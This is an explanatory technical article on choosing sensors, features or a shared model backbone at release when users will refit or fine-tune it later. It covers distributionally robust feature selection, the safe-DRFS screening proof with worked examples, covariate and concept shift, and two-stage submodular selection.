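# Fixing a shared model or sensor set at release when users will adapt it afterwards

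## The two-stage problem: what is fixed at release and what users can still change

A manufacturer of multi-sensor devices has to decide which sensors to build in before it ships the first unit. Its engineers can test many candidates during development, but they keep only some because each sensor adds to the cost of every unit. Buyers then install the device at their own sites, under conditions the engineers never measured, and many retrain its prediction model on local data. They can retrain the model as often as they like, but it can only use readings from the sensors the manufacturer built in.

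*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation as a two-stage problem that arises from industrial needs. First, a developer fixes one part of the system for all users. Then each user adapts the rest to their own environment. The developer has to choose the shared part with that later adaptation in mind, usually without knowing who the users will be.

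Machine-learning models now reach users in much the same way. A developer trains a large general model once, and other people adapt it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading platform for sharing them, and traces adapted models back to the ones they came from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of downloads there go to models fine-tuned from an existing one, and 16% to models trained further on general data. Models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original account for 7% of downloads.

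The shared part need not be technical. *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* (Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of a 26-item mental-health questionnaire that clinics normally use in versions of nine or two items. The three lengths come from a family of related forms. The 26 items are from the patient sheet of PRIME-MD, a diagnostic procedure for family doctors that Spitzer, Williams and colleagues tested on 1,000 patients in *Utility of a New Procedure for Diagnosing Mental Disorders in Primary Care* (1994). Its successor, the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), has between 28 and 58 items, depending on how many a patient can skip. The nine-item version is the PHQ's depression module, presented in *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001). The two-item version keeps the first two of those nine, on low mood and loss of interest (*Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8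 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*).

Short questionnaires can work well. Among 580 interviewed patients, the usual cut-off on the nine-item PHQ-9 correctly identified 88% of those with major depression and 88% of those without. But these figures pool all the patients, so they don't show which questions a particular clinic would most want to ask. A health system that adopts the two-item form can later build a separate risk model for every clinic, but none of those models can use answers to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm, because patients were not asked it.

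### Features, backbones and changing conditions

A feature is one measured input to a model, such as one sensor's reading or the answer to one question. A backbone is the pretrained part of a model that all users receive and build on. It turns a raw input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, and a smaller final part turns those numbers into a prediction. A deployment environment is the set of conditions one user works in. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution, which describes how often each combination of inputs and outputs occurs there.

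Environments can differ in how often inputs occur while the relation between input and output stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift (a covariate is an input). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat. Environments can also differ in the relation itself, so that the same input goes with a different output. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) call this concept shift and note that the two kinds often occur together because an unrecorded variable influences both inputs and outputs.

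Covariate shift calls for different repairs depending on whether a group is underrepresented in the training data or missing from it. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained models to predict from census records whether a person has a job. When the training sample contained too many people aged 25 or under, accuracy on the general population was 69%, and reweighting the existing records to resemble that population raised it to 80%. When the sample contained nobody over 25, there were no older people's records to reweight, but using records from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

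Cai and colleagues then left education out of the inputs, trained a model on West Virginia and tested it on Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Marylanders have more schooling on average, and schooling affects employment, so people with identical remaining inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education back to the West Virginia records raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training on Maryland data.

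This example is artificial, but it should worry a developer. A difference in schooling between two states is ordinary covariate shift as long as schooling is among the inputs. If the developer drops schooling, the same difference changes the relation between the remaining inputs and the output, and reweighting those inputs cannot undo the change. The choice of features therefore partly determines what kind of shift users will face. The danger is greatest for tabular data, where the relation between inputs and output often changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes these changes to missing variables and hidden causes, whereas covariate shift dominates in image tasks, where people label consistently.

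### How users adapt what they receive

Refitting is the most thorough kind of adaptation. The user keeps only the developer's features, discards the model, and fits a new one to local labelled data (inputs paired with their correct outputs). This is quite practical for small models on sensor readings or survey answers, and it is the kind of adaptation that both Hanada and colleagues and Swaroop and colleagues have in mind.

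Few users have the resources to train a large model from scratch, so most fine-tune it, continuing its training on their own labelled data. In linear probing, a more cautious variant, they keep the backbone frozen and train only a new last layer. Like the buyer of a device with built-in sensors, they can then weight the backbone's outputs differently but cannot add to them.

Fine-tuning the whole network lifts that restriction in principle. With unlimited data, a user could move the weights anywhere and the starting point would hardly matter, but real users have little data, so it matters a lot. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of freezing part of a driving model. It compared fine-tuning on full camera images with fine-tuning on images cropped to the central 60% of each dimension. With the image encoder (the part that processes the picture)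 frozen, the crop left extra error on turns equal to 43% of the improvement that fine-tuning achieved on full images. With the encoder free to change, the figure was 19% in one run and 21% in another, and neither was clearly different from zero. A harsher crop, to 30% of each dimension, left 77% even with the encoder free to change. Some of the error that seemed to come from missing information was therefore due to an encoder that could not adjust, and the rest was due to information that really was missing.

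*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a standard way to adapt a pretrained model, but cites earlier findings that it can lower accuracy on data unlike the data the model was last trained on (out-of-distribution accuracy). A user who fine-tunes a model to this year's conditions may therefore make it less accurate next year if conditions change.

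Test-time adaptation automatically updates the model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, and the user may not notice. Without labels, the update has to rely on indirect signals, such as the model's confidence. Personalisation adapts a shared model to one person or one device, and can use any of the methods above. Its distinguishing feature is the small environment, such as one person's voice, gait or heartbeat, often with very few labelled examples.

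### One model for everyone, or one shared part

Distributionally robust learning is the established way to prepare for unknown conditions. The developer writes down an uncertainty set U, the set of deployment distributions that the developer undertakes to cover, and then chooses the model f whose expected loss is lowest in the worst of them:

> min over f, max over P in U: E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ]

Here X stands for the inputs, Y for the output, and E for the average under the distribution P. The developer picks f, the least favourable environment follows, and nobody changes f afterwards.

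In the two-stage problem the developer picks only the shared part S, for instance a set of sensors, and each user then picks a model that works on the readings X(S) of those sensors:

> min over S, max over P in U, min over f: E[ loss(Y, f(X(S))) ]

The second "min" is now to the right of the "max", so users choose their models after they know their environment. Swaroop and colleagues write out this objective for a list of known populations and a fixed number of features. For any given S, the objective's worst case is never higher than that of the best single model, because a user who gains nothing from refitting can keep the shared model.

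The order of the steps can change which sensor a developer should buy. Suppose there are two users, and the quantity they want to predict is

- Y = 2X₁ + X₂ for user A,
- Y = −2X₁ + X₂ for user B.

X₁ and X₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their distribution is the same for both users. The device has room for one sensor, and the loss is squared error.

In the first case, a single linear model must serve both users. With sensor X₁ it predicts bX₁. User A's expected error is (2 − b)² + 1 and user B's is (2 + b)² + 1, where the 1 comes from the unmeasured X₂. Raising b above zero increases B's error, and lowering it below zero increases A's. The worst-case error is therefore smallest at b = 0, where it equals 5 and the model does not use its only sensor. With sensor X₂ the model predicts cX₂, and both users have expected error (1 − c)² + 4. Setting c = 1 reduces this to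 4, so the developer chooses X₂.

Now suppose each user refits. With X₁, user A sets b = 2 and user B sets b = −2, which leaves each with an error of 1. With X₂, c = 1 is already the best fit for both users, so the error stays at 4. The developer therefore chooses X₁ because it gives the lower error after refitting.

| Sensors in the device | Worst-case error, one model for both | Worst-case error, each user refits |
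|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 5 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 4 | 4 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 4 | 0 |

The last row shows that adding X₁ to a device that already has X₂ has no value under the single-model criterion. A developer who tests sensors with one pooled model would therefore discard the sensor that matters most to every user.

In this example, the inputs have the same distribution for A and B, but the relation of output to input differs. This is concept shift, not covariate shift, so a guarantee that assumes covariate shift does not apply. Someone has to supply labels, because unlabelled X₁ readings have the same distribution at both sites and do not indicate which sign is right. Test-time adaptation, which uses only unlabelled readings, therefore could not help either user.

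Choosing X₁ also relies on users refitting the model. If the developer ships a model that suits A, with b = 2, and B never refits, B's error is 4² + 1 = 17, far higher than any error in the table. The two criteria lead to different choices only when the users differ a good deal. If B's coefficient were +1 instead of −2, a shared model on X₁ would have a worst-case error of 1.25, against 4 for X₂, and the developer would choose X₁ under either criterion.

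Clean reversals of sign are probably rare, but an ordinary hidden variable can produce something close to one. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments in which Y rises with X, while an unrecorded cause shifts the average from one environment to the next. A regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Group DRO, a robust method that minimises the worst loss over known groups, made a similar error. Reddy and colleagues prove that good predictions under such hidden shifts require relationships specific to each environment, and show that additional features carrying information about the hidden cause also help. These results support letting users adapt the model and giving them additional features to adapt it with.

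Both objectives are idealised, especially the second. Its inner "min" assumes that every user finds the best possible model for the local environment, which takes enough labelled data and some skill. For a backbone, it is more realistic to replace the "min" with the result of an actual procedure, such as a fixed number of fine-tuning steps on a few hundred examples. The objective then measures robustness after adaptation, which is the adapted model's worst-case performance. A backbone can be robust in this sense but not as released, or the reverse.

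### Choices that an update cannot undo

Sensors are the clearest case of a decision that is hard to reverse. Huang and colleagues give the formal reason, based on a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell. If one stream of readings is a degraded copy of another, with the same delay, then no policy based on the copy can beat the best policy based on the original, even after fine-tuning. The copy is as good only if some optimal decision does not need the lost information. This is sometimes the case, since a model can estimate distance from a single camera, but it cannot infer a car that approaches from outside the frame.

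The problem arose in practice on a full-scale test vehicle. Its factory front camera covers 24.7 degrees, but the driving models the team wanted to use need between 64 and 110. No amount of local data would have made any of the models suitable for that camera, so the team mounted a 102-degree one. Side views also mattered. One model, LTF, which plans from three cameras, completed all five trips on a 143-metre route, but left its lane on both attempts when the team blacked out its two side views. On a human-driven trip, its plans without side views had stayed within a metre of the driven path at the median, so an offline check would have given little warning.

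Adding a camera to one laboratory vehicle is a modest job. Doing the same for every unit already sold is a recall.

The computer inside a device belongs on the same list. Fine-tuning barely changes how long a model takes to run (the difference was 0.18% in one test), so a model that is too slow for its hardware stays too slow. But a delay that looks like a hardware problem sometimes has another cause. Part of the delay on the vehicle came from display tools, which the team could close.

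Data that nobody collected is in one respect worse than a missing sensor, because the gap can take years to fill. A clinic can add a question to its form tomorrow, but it won't have answers from last year's patients, so it will have to wait before it can use a model that needs several years of answers.

By contrast, a software update can change a model's weights, its last layer, the threshold at which it raises an alarm, or the subset of built-in sensors it uses. A backbone falls between these two groups because the developer can publish a better one at any time, but doing so does not change the models that users have already derived from the old one. Each of those users has to adapt again, and on a platform where models are built from other adapted models, some will not know which original theirs came from.

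For users who refit, leaving out a needed sensor is a much worse mistake than including an unnecessary one, because they can give an unnecessary sensor a coefficient of zero but cannot add a missing one. This favours including more sensors, so safe-DRFS, the method of Hanada and colleagues, removes a sensor only if it can prove that no user in the covered range would need it. Where cost or patients' patience sets a hard limit, as in the questionnaire case, the developer has to select under a budget and accept that some users will lack something they need.

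### What proofs, tests and product records can establish

A proof can cover every environment in an uncertainty set, including those nobody has sampled, which no experiment can do. But it holds only under its assumptions. A theorem about linear models under covariate shift, for example, does not apply to the two users above.

Tests of selection methods use real data, in which the tester does not control the relation between inputs and output. They can show that one way of choosing features works better than another on populations the developer has records of, but they support at best an educated guess about a population missing from those records.

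Controlled experiments on adapted models vary either the backbone or the adaptation and keep the other fixed, so experimenters can attribute a gain or loss to the one they varied. The conclusions depend heavily on what they measure. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LTF on 2,667 local samples, its error on held-out recordings fell. But on the road, the tuned model drifted out of its lane on both trips along a route that the untuned model had completed in all five attempts.

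An attack study shows that a failure is possible. If researchers can corrupt a self-updating model by feeding it chosen inputs, the weakness exists whatever the model's average accuracy. Such studies provide little evidence of how often anyone would exploit it in practice.

Records of released products are the only evidence that includes real users, including those who neglect updates or install products in unusual ways. They are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because there is rarely a comparison group, several things change at once, and much of the public information comes from the manufacturers.

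## Proofs that a sensor can safely be left out

Before a manufacturer drops a sensor, it wants to know that no buyer will need it. It can't check this by fitting a model for every buyer, because the number of possible environments is infinite. For one common type of model, it can check without fitting them all, using a method that researchers first developed to save computing time.

The model is the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty (λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients) added to the total loss. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, so the fitted model doesn't use those features. A larger λ usually leaves fewer features in use.

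Safe screening finds some of these zeros without solving the full problem. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains the original rule, SAFE. Each feature has a score, and if the score at the solution is below λ, the feature's coefficient is zero. Because the solution is not yet known, SAFE constructs a region that must contain the relevant part of it and checks whether the score is below λ throughout that region. If it is, the coefficient must be zero.

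Some screening rules are unsafe, meaning they do not guarantee that the solution stays the same (Tran, 2026, *On the Duality between Feature and Sample Screening*). This is a minor risk for a statistician who only wants a faster fit, because a wrongly discarded column of data is still on the disk. A manufacturer cannot add a missing sensor after release, so a safe rule's guarantee matters more here than in the setting it was invented for.

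### From one fit to every user

The safe-DRFS method extends the test from one fit to a whole range of users. The developer has n records, each with the readings of all d candidate sensors and the correct output. Under covariate shift, reweighting these records can imitate another site. If readings like those in record i are twice as common at the site as in the development data, record i gets weight 2. A user with weights w then solves

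> min over b, b₀: Σ wᵢ · loss(yᵢ, b₀ + b·xᵢ) + λ · Σ |bⱼ|

where b holds the coefficients and b₀ is an intercept without a penalty. The developer does not know w, but limits how far each weight can move:

> 1 − δ ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 + δ for every record, and Σ wᵢ = n

These limits define the uncertainty set, and each w in it represents one possible user, who selects the features with non-zero coefficients. The device needs every feature that at least one of these users would select. Safe-DRFS always keeps all of these features, but it may also keep some that no user would select.

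The proof takes one feature at a time. Let αᵢ be the slope of the loss at record i with its sign reversed. For squared loss this is twice the residual, the observed output minus the predicted one. These numbers are the dual values. The score of feature j is

> |Σ wᵢ αᵢ xᵢⱼ|

The score of feature j measures how fast the total loss would fall if the feature's coefficient moved away from zero. The penalty would rise at rate λ. If the score is below λ, the penalty would rise faster than the loss would fall, so the coefficient stays at zero.

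Each user has different dual values, and the developer has computed only one set, from the fit with all weights equal to 1. But a user whose weights are close to 1 should have dual values close to the developer's, and the theory of convex optimisation makes "close" precise. The lasso has a companion problem, its dual, in which any admissible list of dual values gives a lower limit on the cost a user could achieve. For each user, safe-DRFS takes the developer's coefficients as a guess at the solution, along with the developer's dual values, each divided by wᵢ. The duality gap G is the cost of the guessed coefficients minus the lower limit from the guessed dual values. A gap of zero means that the guess is exactly right. Otherwise the user's true dual values lie in a ball around the guessed ones, with radius

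> √( 2ν · G / (1 − δ) )

The constant ν limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. It is 2 for squared loss and 1/4 for logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outputs.

The score can rise only so far inside this ball. Its upper bound is

> |Σ αᵢ xᵢⱼ| + √( Σ wᵢ² xᵢⱼ² ) · √( 2ν · G / (1 − δ) )

where the αᵢ are now the developer's own dual values. The first part is the same for every user, because dividing by wᵢ cancelled the weights. (For logistic loss, it also has a factor of 1 − δ, which keeps the guess admissible.)

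The remaining step is to find the least favourable weights for the second part. Both factors are largest at a corner of the uncertainty set, where half the records have weight 1 − δ and the other half 1 + δ. If n is odd, one record has weight 1. A computer can find the right corner by sorting the records by how much they contribute and giving the heavier weight to the half that contributes most. This avoids checking every corner, of which there are more than 10⁶¹ with 208 records. To make sorting work for the gap, safe-DRFS first replaces G with a simpler upper limit, then maximises the two factors separately. The computation per feature grows as n log n.

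If the resulting bound is below λ, every user in the set would give feature j a coefficient of zero, so the manufacturer can leave the sensor out. This conclusion holds without statistical error for the developer's actual records and every permitted reweighting of them.

### An example with four records

Suppose the developer has four records and two candidate sensors:

| Record | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
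| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2.9 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3.1 |

Here y is exactly 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, so the second sensor has a small but real effect. With squared loss and λ = 8, the lasso shrinks the first coefficient from 3 to b₁ = 2, sets b₂ = 0 and gives an intercept of zero. The residuals are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, so the dual values are 2.2, 1.8, −1.8 and −2.2. The score of x₂ is 2.2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 2.2 = 0.8, far below 8. The score of x₁ is 8, as it must be for a feature with a nonzero coefficient.

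Now let each weight move by up to 10%. At a corner, two records have weight 0.9 and two have 1.1, so Σ wᵢ² xᵢⱼ² is 4.04 for x₂. The simplified limit on the duality gap comes to about 1.63, and 2ν/(1 − δ) is 4/0.9. The bound is therefore

> 0.8 + √(4.04 × 1.63 × 4/0.9) ≈ 6.21

This is below 8, so the developer can drop x₂. At δ = 0.2 the same calculation gives 8.75, so x₂ has to stay.

No user in that range would select x₂. At δ = 0.2 there are six corners, one for each way of choosing two records out of four, and the weighted lasso is easy to solve at each. The highest score for x₂ is about 2.37, when records 1 and 4 gain weight, because the two sensors agree on those records and x₂ becomes a partial substitute for x₁. Weights between the corners do not give a higher score.

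| δ | safe-DRFS bound for x₂ | Highest score for any permitted user | Decision at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | remove |
| 0.05 | 4.58 | 1.20 | remove |
| 0.1 | 6.21 | 1.59 | remove |
| 0.2 | 8.75 | 2.37 | keep |

The true score stays below 8 for every δ less than 1. Starting at a δ of about 0.17, the method keeps a sensor that nobody in any permitted range would use.

Nearly all of this caution comes from the simplified limit on the gap. For squared loss, with q = 1 in the guess and rᵢ for the residuals, the exact gap is

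> G = Σ rᵢ² (wᵢ − 1)² / wᵢ

At δ = 0.2 the gap is never more than 0.175, whereas the simplified limit is 3.04. Each record's weight enters the gap in two places, and the simplified limit takes the worst value in each place separately, so it counts records 1 and 4 as heavy in one place and light in the other. With the exact maximum, the bound for x₂ falls from 8.75 to 2.71, and the developer can drop the sensor after all. Finding the exact maximum also takes only a sort, this time by how much each record's term changes between the two ends of its range.

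The simplification matters even more for small shifts. When δ shrinks to a quarter of its size, the exact gap shrinks to about a sixteenth, but the simplified limit shrinks only to about a quarter. So safe-DRFS could probably be made much less cautious without giving up the guarantee. Tran notes that much recent work on screening seeks tighter regions for the solution, such as domes and ellipsoids instead of balls, but in this example the ball is not the main reason safe-DRFS is so cautious.

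### How large a shift the tests cover

The tests of safe-DRFS used sixteen public datasets, eight with a numerical output and eight with a yes-or-no output. The datasets have between 62 and 52,397 records and between 12 and 2,000 features. For each one, the tests varied λ and the permitted shift and counted the features that the method could remove. They did not measure prediction, since removing a feature with a zero coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. This follows from the theorem for users who match its assumptions, but without measurements of prediction, the tests offer no evidence about other users.

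The method removed more features when λ was large and the permitted shift was small. The team varied λ from its highest useful value, at which the unweighted fit uses no features, down to a hundredth of that value. Even at the highest value, some features had to be kept when the weights were allowed to change, because a reweighted fit might need a larger λ to remove every feature.

The tests measure the size of a shift by V, the largest possible sum of |wᵢ − 1| over all the records. V is about n times δ and never exceeds 1 in the tests. Because V is a total for the whole dataset, a V of 1 lets only half a record's worth of weight move from some records to others. The table shows what that allows for four of the datasets. The last column gives the largest share that a group can reach if it makes up half of the development data.

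| Dataset | Records | Largest change in any weight | Largest share for a group that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| colon_cancer | 62 | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| sonar | 208 | 0.48% | 50.2% |
| cpusmall | 8,192 | 0.012% | 50.006% |
| blog_feedback | 52,397 | 0.0019% | 50.001% |

These shifts are tiny. If the developer of cpusmall collected another 8,192 records at random from the same site, the share of such a group would typically differ from 50% by about 0.55 percentage points, roughly ninety times the change the test allows. Differences between customers would normally be even larger. Allowing the group's share to rise to 55% would require δ = 0.1, which corresponds to a V of about 819 on this dataset.

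The tests show that the calculation works and finds removable features when users' data is almost identical to the development data, but not how many sensors a manufacturer could remove while still covering customers who differ noticeably. With the present bound, it may be very few.

### The 2024 method

The same group had tried larger changes with an earlier method. In *Distributionally Robust Safe Screening* (2024), Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, three of whom worked at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, applied safe screening to both features and training records when the records' weights are unknown. They limited the sum of squared changes in weight, Σ (wᵢ − 1)², rather than each change. To set the limit, they supposed that the weight of every record in one of the two classes changed by the same amount, up to 10%, and then allowed any other pattern of changes with the same sum of squares.

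On the sonar data, with a 2% change, the method screened out 29% of the features, or about 17, at one value of λ. The limit is looser than "2%" suggests. The class has 97 records, so a single record's weight can change by about 20% if no other weight moves. If all 208 weights move, the total change can reach about 2.8, compared with at most 1 in the safe-DRFS tests on the same dataset.

This looks better for a manufacturer, but the two results are hard to compare directly. The 2024 method used a squared hinge loss, which ignores records that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, while safe-DRFS used logistic loss. The 2024 feature tests also covered only three datasets. Hanada and colleagues chose to limit the sum of squares because it made the calculation manageable, and suggested that a limit on the sum of absolute changes might better describe real changes in a dataset.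 The total V in the later tests is a sum of absolute changes, though safe-DRFS enforces it through the limit on each weight.

The 2024 work also includes a version for deep networks. It applies screening only to the last layer of ResNet50, an image model, and treats the earlier layers as fixed, which resembles linear probing. When the system was trained on 6,000 images to tell airplanes from automobiles, screening rates were similar to those for the simpler models. But the experiment screened training images, not features, so it doesn't show which camera, or which output of the backbone, a developer could remove. If users fine-tune the earlier layers, the last layer's inputs change and the proof no longer applies.

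### The same question for training data

A developer who ships training data with a product, so that each user can build a customised model, must similarly choose which records to include. *Distributionally Robust Safe Sample Elimination under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for deleting records that no user would need, provided each user's reweighting of the data stays within a stated range. The method relies on models such as the support vector machine, a classifier whose solution depends only on records near the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. If a record stays on the correct side and away from the boundary under every permitted reweighting, deleting it does not change any user's model.

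Feature screening corresponds to record screening in the dual problem. Tran proved that removing features from a problem of this type and then taking its dual gives the same result as taking the dual first and then removing the corresponding records. The theorem does not cover the conditions that make removal safe, but it helps explain why one group could use nearly the same calculation for sensors and for training data.

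The data version has the advantage that it can handle non-linear models through kernels, which replace a record's features with measures of its similarity to other records. Feature screening cannot use kernels, because a kernel method never produces a list of separate features to remove.

Deleting only records that provably make no difference may not save much storage. Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift*, therefore dropped the requirement that every user's model stay the same. Their method looks for a coreset, a small subset of the training data, that keeps an upper bound on the worst-case error low. It builds the subset greedily, one step at a time, with no proof that it finds the best one. Accepting this weaker guarantee is often reasonable for data, because a developer who keeps an archive can send a user the missing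 records later.

### Users outside the guarantee

"Safe" in safe-DRFS means safe for a particular fitting procedure. In the four-record example, x₂ has a real effect on y, and the lasso drops it only because λ = 8 is high. A user who set λ = 0.5 would get a coefficient of 0.0375 for x₂. A user who applied no penalty would recover both true coefficients and predict every record exactly.

Leaving out x₂ loses little in this case. An unpenalised fit without x₂ has an average squared error of 0.01, while the fit the guarantee covers, with a coefficient of 2 on x₁, has an error of 1.01. In other cases, a sensor that a heavy penalty removes could matter a good deal to users who penalise less. By choosing λ, the developer in effect decides for every user how useful a sensor must be to be kept.

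Users may also change the effective penalty without meaning to. The loss is a sum over records, so the same λ has less effect relative to the loss when there is more data. A user who kept λ = 8 but had twenty copies of each of the four records would select x₂. The developer cannot cover everyone by running the test at the lowest λ any user might choose, because the lasso sometimes selects a feature at a high λ and drops it at a lower one. A different loss function would also need its own proof.

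A more basic assumption is that every user fits a model to the developer's records, only with different weights. Most buyers who refit a model would use local records instead. Even if their site matches the development site exactly, chance differences between the samples can change which features the lasso selects. *Bolasso* (2008) uses this instability to filter out irrelevant features. It refits the lasso on many random resamples of a dataset and keeps only the features that every fit selects. This removes irrelevant features because their selection varies between resamples, while relevant ones are selected consistently. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (2009) supports the procedure with proofs that hold for suitable values of λ.

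A developer who has to serve every user needs the union of the features those users would select, whereas Bolasso takes the intersection across resamples. A resample is a reweighting in which each record's weight is the number of times it was drawn, and more than a third of the records usually get weight zero. If safe-DRFS permitted a range of weights wide enough to include such ordinary sampling differences, the union would probably include many features that some user selects only by chance. A narrow range avoids this, but then the guarantee does not strictly cover a user with fresh data from the same site. Losing irrelevant features does no harm, but the developer could also lose a weak, useful feature that a few users would select for good reason.

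The restriction to linear models can cause worse mistakes. Suppose the four records keep the same sensor readings, but y is the product of x₁ and x₂, so the outputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Neither sensor has any linear relation to y. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.94 for both, and safe-DRFS would remove both. Yet the two sensors together determine y exactly, and a small decision tree could learn the rule. The developer can guard against this by adding the product as a third candidate feature and keeping every sensor that any retained feature needs, but this only works for combinations someone thought of before release.

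The proof also covers only covariate shift. Reweighting changes how much each record counts, but it cannot change the output that goes with a given input. It also cannot add inputs that the developer never recorded, such as people over 25, who were missing from the census sample. If a sensor's effect reverses at some site, or an unrecorded cause makes a previously useless sensor informative there, safe-DRFS may already have removed that sensor, and the proof would still be valid. This is a serious limitation because removing a sensor can itself cause concept shift, as in the example of schooling and employment.

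A developer with labelled data from a few pilot sites can look for such changes before release. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) presents an algorithm, DataShifts, that estimates the covariate shift and the concept shift between two datasets. Its error guarantees are useful here because samples from pilot sites are often small. When one site has inputs the other never produces, the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined because there is nothing to compare those inputs with, so the algorithm uses a revised measure. A low estimate across the pilot sites would be encouraging, but a later customer's data could still differ.

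Finally, safe-DRFS does not take a budget as an input. It might prove that two of sixty sensors are unnecessary and leave the manufacturer with 58, even if the casing has room for ten. It does not rank those 58, and it applies the same test to a cheap thermometer and an expensive camera. Raising λ until only ten remain would meet the limit, but the guarantee would then apply only to users who penalise their own models just as heavily. Swaroop and colleagues start from the budget instead.

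## Choosing a limited set of features: guarantees and tests

A manufacturer choosing ten of sixty candidate sensors has about 75 billion possible sets, too many to test one by one. The shortcuts with the strongest guarantees come from the theory of submodular functions, which describe diminishing returns.

### Choosing a set for others to choose from

Balkanski, Krause and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Sparse Combinatorial Representations via Two-stage Submodular Maximization*, posed a problem with the same two stages as device design. A developer first keeps at most l items out of a large collection. Each user then picks at most k of those l items, and a function fⱼ gives the value of user j's pick. The developer wants the highest total:

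> max over S with |S| ≤ l: Σ Fⱼ(S), where Fⱼ(S) = max over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k: fⱼ(T)

One test used 575 Wikipedia articles on machine learning as the items and 23 subtopics as the "users", each of which needed a few representative articles. In a device, l could be the number of sensors in the casing and k the number the battery can run at once.

A function f is submodular if an item never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

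> f(A + v) − f(A) ≥ f(B + v) − f(B) whenever A is part of B and v is not in B

A second smoke detector in the same kitchen, for example, adds less than the first. If f also never falls when an item joins the set, the developer can use a greedy method, adding whichever item raises f most until the set is full. The resulting set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

The developer's total need not be submodular, even when every user's own function is, as an example adapted from Balkanski and colleagues shows. Sensor P detects fault 1, sensor Q detects fault 2, sensor R detects both, and sensor T detects fault 3. The battery can run two sensors at a time. In a device with P and Q, adding T gains nothing, because any two of the three sensors detect two faults. In a device with P, Q and R, adding T raises the number of detected faults from two to three, because the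 user can now run R and T together. T adds more to the larger device, so the total is not submodular and the greedy guarantee no longer applies.

Balkanski and colleagues therefore built two other algorithms. One solves a continuous version of the problem, in which an item can be partly in the set, and then rounds the answer. Its guarantee approaches 63% as k grows, but it is below 32% at k = 10, and the formula gives a negative number at k = 2. The other is a local search that repeatedly swaps one item for a better one. It guarantees about 32% for coverage functions, which count how many things a set covers. Nikolaou, Stouras and colleagues (2025), in *Online Two-Stage Submodular Maximization*, raised the guarantee to 52% at k = 5 and 55% at k = 10 for functions made up of capped sums, which include coverage functions. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP, which most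 computer scientists think is false.

These percentages are a poor guide to which algorithm does best in practice. On the Wikipedia articles, local search came close to an upper limit on the best possible value, while the continuous method usually did worse than simple variants of greedy selection.

Features often don't have diminishing returns at all, which is a bigger problem for a device maker. For example, when the output is the product of two sensor readings, neither sensor helps without the other, so a greedy method has no basis for picking either one first. The guarantees apply to features only where such combinations are absent or weak.

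### The average user and the worst-served user

Choosing sensors by their total value across users can leave a minority badly served. If there is room for only one sensor, and one is worth 1 to each of nine users while another is worth 8 to a tenth user, the first has the higher total and the tenth user gets nothing.

The total has the advantage that a developer can estimate it for people who haven't bought the product yet. *Data Summarization at Scale* (Mitrovic, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that wants a short list of waiting places for its drivers. Demand changes from day to day, with ice rinks busy in winter and the waterfront in summer, but past and future days come from roughly the same distribution. With enough past days, a list's average value on those days is close to its average value in future. The worst case can't be estimated this way,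 because the worst-off of a hundred recorded users may be far better off than the worst-off of the next million.

Robust sensor placement optimizes directly for the worst case. In *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) consider problems such as choosing where to measure to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty anywhere, or placing sensors to detect outbreaks. They present the Submodular Saturation algorithm for problems with several possible objectives.

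Plain greedy selection can fail badly here. Suppose there are two users and room for two sensors. Sensor P is worth 1 to the first user only, sensor Q is worth 1 to the second user only, and sensor R is worth 0.01 to both. Greedy selection on the worst-served user's value takes R first, because P or Q alone leaves one user with nothing. Whichever sensor it adds next, one user still gets only 0.01, although P and Q together would have given both users 1. The developer can avoid this by setting a target, say 1, counting each user's value only up to that target, and adding up the capped values. A sum of capped submodular functions is still submodular, so greedy selection is reliable again, and in this example it picks P and Q.

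Nikolaou and colleagues also study a developer who can revise the set as users arrive. The developer chooses a set before learning the next user's function, and can then change it for the user after that. They compare the results with the guaranteed share (55% at k = 10, for instance) of what the best fixed set could have achieved in hindsight. The total shortfall grows at most with the square root of the number of users, so the upper limit on the average shortfall per user after 10,000 users is a tenth of the limit after 100.

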